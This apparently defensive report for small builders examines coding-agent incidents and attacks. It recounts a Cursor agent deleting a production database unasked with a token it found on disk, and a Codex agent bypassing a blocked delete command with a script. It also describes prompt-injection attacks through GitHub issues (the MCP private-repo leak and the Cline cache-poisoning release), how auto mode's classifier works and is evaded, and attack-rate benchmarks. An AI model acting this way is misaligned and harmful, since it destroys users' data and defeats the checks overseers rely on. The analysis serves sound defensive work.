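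3. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It searched for a token that would let it do this, and found the domain token in a file unrelated to its task.
5. It sent one request to Railway's API, naming the volume and the deletion operation, `volumeDelete`. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database.
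6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway confirms the main technical facts: the request, the token's source and the immediate deletion.

The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane does not say whether they did, or whether the agent used the wrong volume's identifier. If they shared it, that would be a fault in PocketOS's own setup, and even careful work in staging could damage production.

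On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Businesses that had signed up during those three months were still paying through Stripe but no longer had accounts in the database.

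More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It restored the data on Sunday. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane wrote in his post that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply, so the 30 minutes must be counted from a later contact. The customers' outage lasted most of a weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

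### What a token for managing domains could do

Crane thought of the token in terms of the job he had created it for, but Railway's system checked only what the token permitted. It was an account token, the broadest type. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation page, an account token can perform any API action its owner can, across all the owner's resources.

Crane complained that every Railway token had full permissions and that Railway offered no way to limit them by environment, resource or operation. Abdelwahab replied that narrower token types existed, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The current documentation supports each of them on a different point.

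| Token type | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | All the owner's workspaces and resources | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project, for staging | The staging environment | No, unless staging shared the volume |
| Project, for production | The production environment | Apparently yes |
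| OAuth (access that a user grants to an outside app) | Whatever the user approved | Only if the user had approved it |

Railway did let customers limit a token by environment, as Abdelwahab wrote. But its documentation describes no way to limit account, workspace or project tokens by operation, which supports Crane's complaint. Managing a live site's domains presumably requires access to production. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of Crane's other projects, but may still have let it delete this volume. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and Railway's ordinary token types do not seem to include one.

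Before storing a token, a builder can create a throwaway volume in the same environment and try to delete the volume with that token. If the deletion works, the token is too powerful for the job, whatever its label.

### The 48 hours that the API skipped

Soft deletion means that a system hides deleted data and erases it only after a delay. Railway's dashboard already worked this way, giving customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Volume deletions through the API took effect immediately. People mostly use the dashboard, while scripts and agents mostly use the API, so agents usually lacked this protection.

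Eleven days before PocketOS lost its volume, another Railway customer lost one the same way. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how the customer found two volumes attached to the same database, tried to remove the spare through the API, and deleted the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and that the API documentation warned of this.

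The forum does not show the exact day of the reply. The reply describes immediate deletion as current behaviour, so it was almost certainly written before Railway changed the API in the last days of April, though perhaps not before PocketOS's loss. It is good evidence that Railway's staff knew of the gap and treated it as documented behaviour. That makes it harder to accept that the route had been forgotten, as Cooper's later description of it as a "legacy endpoint" suggests. The reply doesn't show that anyone at Railway had considered what an agent might do with the route.

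The forum post doesn't mention an agent. The customer writes "I deleted" and may have typed the request by hand. Abdelwahab argues that agents are more prone to such errors because a human knows that production and staging are different. That may be true on average, but this customer knew the difference and still deleted the wrong volume. An API that erases a database on one request is also dangerous when a person uses it.

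The customer had asked whether Railway had any copy from before the deletion, and the employee offered none. Yet Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not they set up their own. The employee referred to a duplicate thread, so the customer may have received more help there. Crane's post, by contrast, drew more than 6.8 million views. Builders can't count on AWS finding a hidden snapshot or a chief executive stepping in.

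Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. The company said it would review how it presents token types. It also recommends its hosted MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects to share and gives the agent a fixed set of tools.

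The hosted server's fixed set of tools limits only what an agent can do through that server. The PocketOS agent used a token it found on disk, and it could still do that if such a token were there. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue therefore goes too far.

The delay has limits too. A deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday that nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday is 63 hours old, well past the window. The delay also doesn't help when an agent connects to the database and deletes rows, because it only applies to removing the volume.

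Applying the same question to each link in the PocketOS chain gives these results:

| Change to the chain | Would PocketOS have kept its data? |
|---|---|
| No credential mismatch | Yes, that day. Such faults are routine, and another would have come |
| The agent stops and asks | Yes, but nothing in the setup forced it to |
| No token in a file the agent could read | Yes, unless it found another login |
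| A token limited to staging | Yes, if staging had its own volume, but the token couldn't have managed live domains |
| A token limited to domain operations | Yes |
| A 48-hour delay in the API | Yes, after a short outage, if someone noticed in time |
| A daily backup with another provider | All but the last day's changes |

Crane could have made two of these changes without Railway's help: keeping the token out of the agent's reach and keeping a recent backup elsewhere. The backup is more dependable because it would also have covered a mistaken command by Crane or a failure at Railway. It would have cut the gap from three months to at most a day. Crane notes that Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He apparently hadn't taken this in, just as Grigorev hadn't known what would happen to his snapshots.

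### Written rules and the agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent generated a reply saying that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it had been given, which headlines called a confession.

Language models answer every question, including one like Crane's, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. That conversation already included the rules, the deletion and the owner's demand for an explanation, so an apology listing the broken rules was a likely answer. Models don't have dependable access to the causes of their earlier outputs. "I guessed" is therefore weak evidence of what led to the deletion, and "I decided to do it on my own" is not evidence of a motive. Futurism similarly says that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable.

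Parts of the text are still useful because someone can check them. It quotes rules that Crane says match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. A log of the commands the agent ran before the deletion would be much better evidence, because it could show whether the agent ever looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Crane's post includes only the final request.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's claim that both sets of rules failed at once. That fairly describes the outcome, but one of the rules did not quite apply. The Cursor rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The project's rule against guessing was broad enough to apply, but it is hard to follow because a wrong assumption rarely looks like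 a guess to whoever is making it.

Grigorev's instruction was far more specific. He told the agent that this was production, that it should delete only the new resources, and that it should show him the list first. When he gave that instruction, a destroy command would have deleted only the duplicates, but after the archive replaced the state file, the same command deleted production. Nothing outside the model checked whether the command still complied with his instruction.

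Blocking specific commands is a stronger safeguard than a written rule, but an agent may find another way to do the same thing. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which Codex, barred from using the usual file-deletion command, wrote a short Python script that deleted the files anyway. The story is second-hand, but the method is easy. A command filter would also have had trouble catching the PocketOS deletion, which was an ordinary web request with the dangerous word buried inside. Crane says Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive actions in production, and why they did not stop this one remains unexplained.

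Written rules probably prevent some bad actions, but a token that can't delete volumes is a more reliable control. These two cases can't show how many bad actions the rules prevent, because people don't usually publish reports when an agent leaves a database alone.

### Model, user or provider

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and puts off discussing the model's share of the blame. He stresses that he used an expensive flagship model with explicit safety rules, as vendors advise. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had a token with full permissions, which puts most of the blame on the customer and his agent. Each man had a business reason for his account. Abdelwahab was more candid than Cooper in a post for Railway, admitting that the token setup steered people towards too much access. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

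Some readers blamed Crane. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes. Crane didn't know the token could delete anything, and he had not given it to the agent. But he had left it where the agent could read it, had not checked its scope, and had relied on backups whose limits Railway had documented.

The model is also partly to blame. When the agent hit a login problem in staging, it deleted a volume without being asked, using a credential from an unrelated file. An ordinary script for managing domains could have held the same token for years without deleting anything. Anthropic and Cursor can make such actions rarer by changing how they train and instruct their products, although Abdelwahab's remark that a next-word predictor does what a next-word predictor does treats the behaviour as fixed.

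Unlike Crane, Grigorev blames himself. He says he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. His reasons are sound, but he may be too generous to Claude Code. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have done what the agent did, which was to unpack the production state into the working folder and then run destroy. But the agent had also given him the right advice at the start, which he rejected, so a human contractor with the same record would get some credit as well as some blame.

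Large companies have the same argument. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December followed changes made by Amazon's own AI coding tool, and that Amazon calls the cause "user error". That may be accurate, but it does not identify which missing control let one person's error spread so far.

Builders may need to guard against failures that are their provider's fault. Railway was at fault for not delaying deletion, and its fix now protects every customer, including those who have never heard of soft deletion. Builders couldn't have made that change themselves, but those who wait for their provider to find the next gap may discover it first. They can keep a recent copy of their database where neither the agent nor its tokens can reach it.

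## What people approve when an agent asks permission

Grigorev's coding agent was in bypass mode when it destroyed his course platform, so it probably never asked him first. Permission prompts require the user to approve an action before it runs. Turning them back on helps only if the user reads the request and understands what the action would do. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 86% of participants approved a clearly dangerous command.

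### One planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

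Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

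| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a human tester and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to requests after approving many of them. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving without close attention from their daily work, or not understood what they were reading. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got past 50 prompts,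 so the 5% may come from a small group.

Anthropic was comparing its own product, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It says auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. It doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they resembled the cases it had tuned auto mode to catch. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

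The testers also had little to lose, since they were paid and working in a test environment, whereas a builder who approves a deletion may lose her customers' records. She also knows her project, which should help her notice a command that doesn't belong in it. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A test with one planted command is also a poor model of real work, where dangerous actions often look ordinary. Crane, for example, might have learned very little from a prompt that showed only the identifier of PocketOS's volume. The 13.6% is therefore a weak estimate of how often any particular builder would catch a bad command. Still, these flaws would have to be severe to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%, at least for commands that look dangerous.

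### Plans, code and prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had put the figure at 93% in March. Most prompts are for routine commands, so even someone who read every word would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. So they do object when they see a description of the whole job. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a danger hidden in a plan.

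Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reading the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command that copies a password or deletes a folder may leave no trace in the code.

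Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts. Either way, the result gives little reason to think that knowing about incidents makes people more careful. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

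### Standing permissions

Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

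Most of these rules seem very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run by an interpreter such as Python or Node. Those are probably shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything.

A rule for Python sounds much narrower than that, but it can let an agent do anything the builder's own account can do. Suppose a builder's agent runs her tests with Python twenty times a day, and she gets tired of approving them, so she adds a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`. The rule checks only how the command begins, and Python runs whatever code it is given. That code can delete her home folder, read the file that holds her cloud keys, or send a web request like the one that erased PocketOS's volume. It can also start any other program on the laptop, including programs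 that her rules don't allow.

A rule that allows only the exact test command would be better, but that command would still run whatever the test files contain, and the agent can edit those files.

Individual permission prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

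*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a common command for deleting temporary files before a rebuild. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two sample projects it removed only temporary files, and in the other it removed the source code and its history. The approval prompt would look identical in both, so even a rested, attentive builder would have to open that file to know what the command would delete.

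Software also shouldn't assume that someone who has approved an action many times wants it approved permanently. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Thirteen of the 18 worked for companies with more than 500 people, so builders barely feature in the interviews. But a builder who clicks "don't ask again" because they are tired of prompts also creates a lasting rule.

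### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the check that replaces the prompts. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to the second model, the classifier.

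The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it withholds tool results because they could contain hostile text. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

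Auto mode ignores standing rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the Python rule, because the commands they allow would never reach the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A builder who switches to Manual mode for delicate work, expecting to approve each command herself, may get less review than before.

In Anthropic's tests in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the change's history.

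Anthropic wrote then that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August experiment is consistent with this because it compared auto mode with what people typically do. A builder who reads and understands each command would lose something by switching, but the experiment suggests that fewer builders do this than think they do.

### Real sessions and outside tests

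Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was. The severity scale ran from 0 to 10, with 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

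These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six serious accidents. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the accidents, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no accidents. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Auto mode was still optional in those months, so users had also chosen which mode to use. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so people working on live databases may have kept manual approval and had more chances to do serious damage. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

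Auto mode has done worse in independent tests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that an early version let through 81% of unsafe actions on tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous. They stress that this isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. *Shall We Approve?* found harm in 14.8% of its test tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. That test used a different company's model as the classifier, so it measures auto mode's design, not the product Anthropic ships. Anthropic also hired testers to attack auto mode, and they got some harmful actions past it even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

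Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In March, Willison (2026) said he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections far more than a check that relies on a model's judgement.

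The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues for using both a sandbox and the classifier. It points out that for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode is bypass mode, which has no checks. That seems right for builders, because a strict sandbox takes work to set up and maintain, and a builder who gives up on it is better off with the classifier than with nothing.

### The change of default

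Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for team plans on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which individuals and small teams use. Users who had pinned another mode kept it. Enterprise plans and access through the Claude API and cloud providers stayed opt-in to give administrators, whom most builders don't have, time to review the change.

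On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

In Claude Code, the starting mode no longer depends on the plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code from version 2.1.283 onwards. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against a later version on 12 November, lists exceptions that still start in Manual mode, including sessions that a script starts with `claude -p` and agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK.

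Those exceptions matter to a builder who schedules an agent to work overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt. She has to choose a mode herself, and if she chooses bypass mode to keep the job from stalling, neither a person nor a classifier will review the agent's actions.

### What a builder can review

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. At twenty seconds each, five actions take less than two minutes to review and five hundred take nearly three hours. A builder who adopted an agent to save time won't spend that long on reviews every day, so she should assume that she will approve minor prompts without reading them.

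She can expect more from reviewing plans, because a plan comes before the work and she can compare it with what she meant. Grigorev spotted the mistake in his Terraform plan at once, but his agent hadn't waited for him. Still, approving a plan doesn't force the agent to follow it, so a good plan doesn't justify leaving a powerful key where the agent can use it.

Rare actions that can't be undone are also worth a builder's own review, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production. In Claude Code, she can set an "ask" rule for chosen tools, such as those that issue refunds or deploy code, and Claude Code then won't approve them automatically in any mode, including auto and bypass. These rules probably work best on a tool with a single purpose, because an agent can get around a rule that looks for a particular shell command.

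Seeing fewer prompts won't by itself make her read them, since the testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions. Before she answers, she should look up what the action will affect, for example which database the command names and when she last backed it up. None of these studies tested whether people review well under such conditions, so this advice is an inference.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without professional software backgrounds to set limits for an agent in plain language. Salerno and colleagues summarise the results for 113 participants, who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer, and participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching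 actions when asked.

Experienced users often watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. Resilient Cyber summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching works when an agent drifts gradually into the wrong approach, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

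For everything else, the automated check is likely to do better than she would, but it will miss things. Suppose her agent attempts one clearly dangerous action a month, and auto mode catches 89% of such actions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through within a year is 1 − 0.89¹², or about 75%. The damage will depend on what the agent's keys permit and whether she has a backup that the agent can't delete with them.

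## A public issue that leaks private code

The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS involved no attacker. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could take over a developer's agent by posting a bug report (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The company ran the demonstration on repositories it had set up for the purpose, so nobody lost real data. The following January someone tried a similar attack on the coding-tool company Cline, and in February an unauthorised version of Cline's software reached the public.

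### From a stranger's issue to a public pull request

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can normally post an issue, which is a bug report or a request. Anyone can also read the repository's pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

The user in the demonstration had a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones for personal projects. Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant Labs posted an issue on the game's repository with instructions for any agent that read it. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues.

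| Event | Where information went | Did the account permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger posts an issue | Hostile text enters the public repository | Yes, for anyone |
| The agent lists the open issues | Hostile text enters the prompt | Yes |
| The agent reads the private repositories | Private data enters the prompt | Yes |
| The agent opens a pull request on the game | Private data reaches a public page | Yes |

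The user had typed only one harmless request, but the pull request disclosed details of the private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack didn't use a bug in the server. The agent could read private data because the server works with the user's own account. For the same reason, Invariant Labs says GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server. This is the confused deputy again, since the account permitted everything the agent did.

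Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent before it opened the private repositories. Invariant Labs observes that many people choose "Always Allow" instead.

In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* showed the same leak as the 2025 demonstration in Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own product for running agents on repositories. An outsider's issue in an organisation's public repository led the agent to disclose data from the organisation's private repositories. This was also a researcher's test.

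### The attack on Cline

Cline makes an open-source coding agent, whose command-line version users get from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a Claude-based agent to its GitHub repository to sort incoming issues. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this second agent by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands.

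The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists further attempts to reach the company on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but Cline did not act. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Someone else had already tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name resembled that of an official GitHub account had posted the issue on 28 January (UTC), with instructions to the agent in the title. Khan had tested the technique in a public copy of Cline's repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker probably found it there.

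The issue-sorting agent could only read the GitHub repository and write to issues, so it had no permission to publish software. But automated jobs in a GitHub repository can share a cache, a store of files that makes later runs faster. An attacker who controlled the agent's shell could plant files in that cache, and Cline's nightly release job would load and run them with access to the publishing tokens. Cline used the same npm package for its nightly and main releases, so a token for the nightly release could also publish the main one.

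After Khan's post, Cline tried to revoke those tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the staff thought they had finished. On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have Cline tokens that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him the next day that none of the old tokens worked. On 17 February someone used the npm token Cline had missed to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs with access to its owner's accounts. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

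The evidence connecting the January issue to the February release is strong but indirect. Khan found that the nightly release job had failed in odd ways between 31 January and 3 February. The failures were consistent with a poisoned cache, but he couldn't tell how the intruder had got in. He says the publisher of version 2.3.0 was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Bargury attributes the issue and the release to the same person with high confidence. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw, and says only that a third party used the token.

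Rizwan considers the actual harm low because the release contained no malicious code. Bargury objects to the low severity rating. The harm was small mainly because whoever held the token did little with it. Khan points out that Cline has millions of installations and that a malicious update to its editor extension would have run with each developer's full permissions.

Cline is a startup with a large audience, but a lone developer could add the same kind of agent to a repository in an afternoon. Rizwan now compares giving such an agent shell access to giving every GitHub user shell access. Cline has dropped long-lived npm tokens, and its staff now test that a revoked credential no longer works instead of trusting a management page. A builder can do the same by trying the old token after revoking it.

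### Why models follow the wrong instructions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes prompt injection to the fact that the model receives the owner's request and an issue filed by a stranger as one continuous sequence of text. The labels that mark a passage as the user's words or a tool's output are part of the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to respect these labels but does not guarantee that it will.

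Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website mixes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, because the same network processes everything in the prompt.

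A useful agent also has to follow some instructions that its owner didn't write. If a project's setup guide lists a command to run, the developer usually wants the agent to run it. An issue is a request to change the code, so an agent assigned to fix issues can't ignore everything in them that looks like an instruction.

Attackers can exploit this by making a harmful request look like ordinary work. Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, a benchmark of malicious requests posing as normal GitHub issues. Attacks that asked coding agents to install a disguised package succeeded 96.6% of the time, and those that tried to weaken the agents' safety settings by changing their configuration files succeeded 84.7% of the time. These rates are much higher than those in most recent tests of prompt injection, perhaps because the requests didn't conflict with anything the developer had asked for, so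 a model trained to spot out-of-place instructions would have little to notice.

### One token and one mailbox

GitHub's MCP server, used with one broad token, gave the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta without any other tools. The agent could read strangers' issues, read private repositories and write to public pages.

A mailbox creates the same risk. Fowler (2026) points out in *Agentic Email* that strangers can write to it, that it holds sensitive information, and that the agent can send messages from it. An attacker could also request a password reset for one of the owner's accounts and persuade the agent to forward the link. A builder who has kept outside text away from her agent can therefore undo that protection by connecting her email.

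The trifecta can also build up gradually. Suppose an agent can read a customer database but can't read anything from outsiders or send anything out. Its owner connects the support mailbox, read-only, so the agent can look up whoever is complaining. A month later she turns on web access so it can check documentation. Each change seems minor, but after the second, a hostile email could get the agent to send customer data out over the web.

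Web access lets an agent send information out as well as bring it in. Willison warns that a request to load an image from an outside server can carry stolen data. Hackaday describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got a Claude agent to reveal its owner's employer and home town through which links it followed. Anthropic responded by stopping the agent from following links on outside pages.

Private material also reaches public repositories outside researchers' tests. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Restricting where an agent can publish would help against such leaks, whether or not an attacker caused them.

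The trifecta tests for data theft, so it misses some other kinds of damage. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete a website is dangerous even if it has no secrets to leak.

### Attack rates in 2026

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex in a study commissioned by Anthropic. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with hostile text reaching the agent through its tools. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action that could hurt the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which scans tool results for hostile instructions and warns the model about them.

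In bypass mode, without added safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, did much worse, both with OpenAI's automatic review and with full access.

The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that gives the attacker several tries. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports its results for current models. OpenAI has also run its own tests of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Of OpenAI's results, only the figure for attacks through tools and outside content appears here.

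| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, automatic review on | 0% | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, no review | 0.09% (average of recent Claude models) | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's own test, average success | Not tested | 3.77% |

After zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%. That is the upper limit with 95% confidence, which a common statistical rule estimates as three divided by the number of attempts. The rule assumes that all 720 attempts were independent, but ten runs of one scenario are closer to one test repeated. With 72 independent scenarios, the limit would be about 4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

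Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models had faced them before. A real attacker can practise on the model a builder uses. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time.

The attacker's skill can change the result more than the choice of model does. In a public contest that Gray Swan describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 0.5% of those against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times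 as often. OpenAI found that its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

Rankings can change between tests too. In OpenAI's own test, its two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, with attack success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. On Gray Swan's benchmark they did much worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. Rates also depend on the agent's task, and VentureBeat notes that Claude Opus 4.8's varied about tenfold across four kinds of use. In coding, an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards on.

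A builder therefore can't treat one percentage from a system card as her own risk. The tests are stronger evidence that current models differ widely and that the best ones resist known attacks far better than models did a year earlier.

### A small rate over many exposures

If each hostile exposure succeeds with probability p, and exposures are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n exposures is:

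1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

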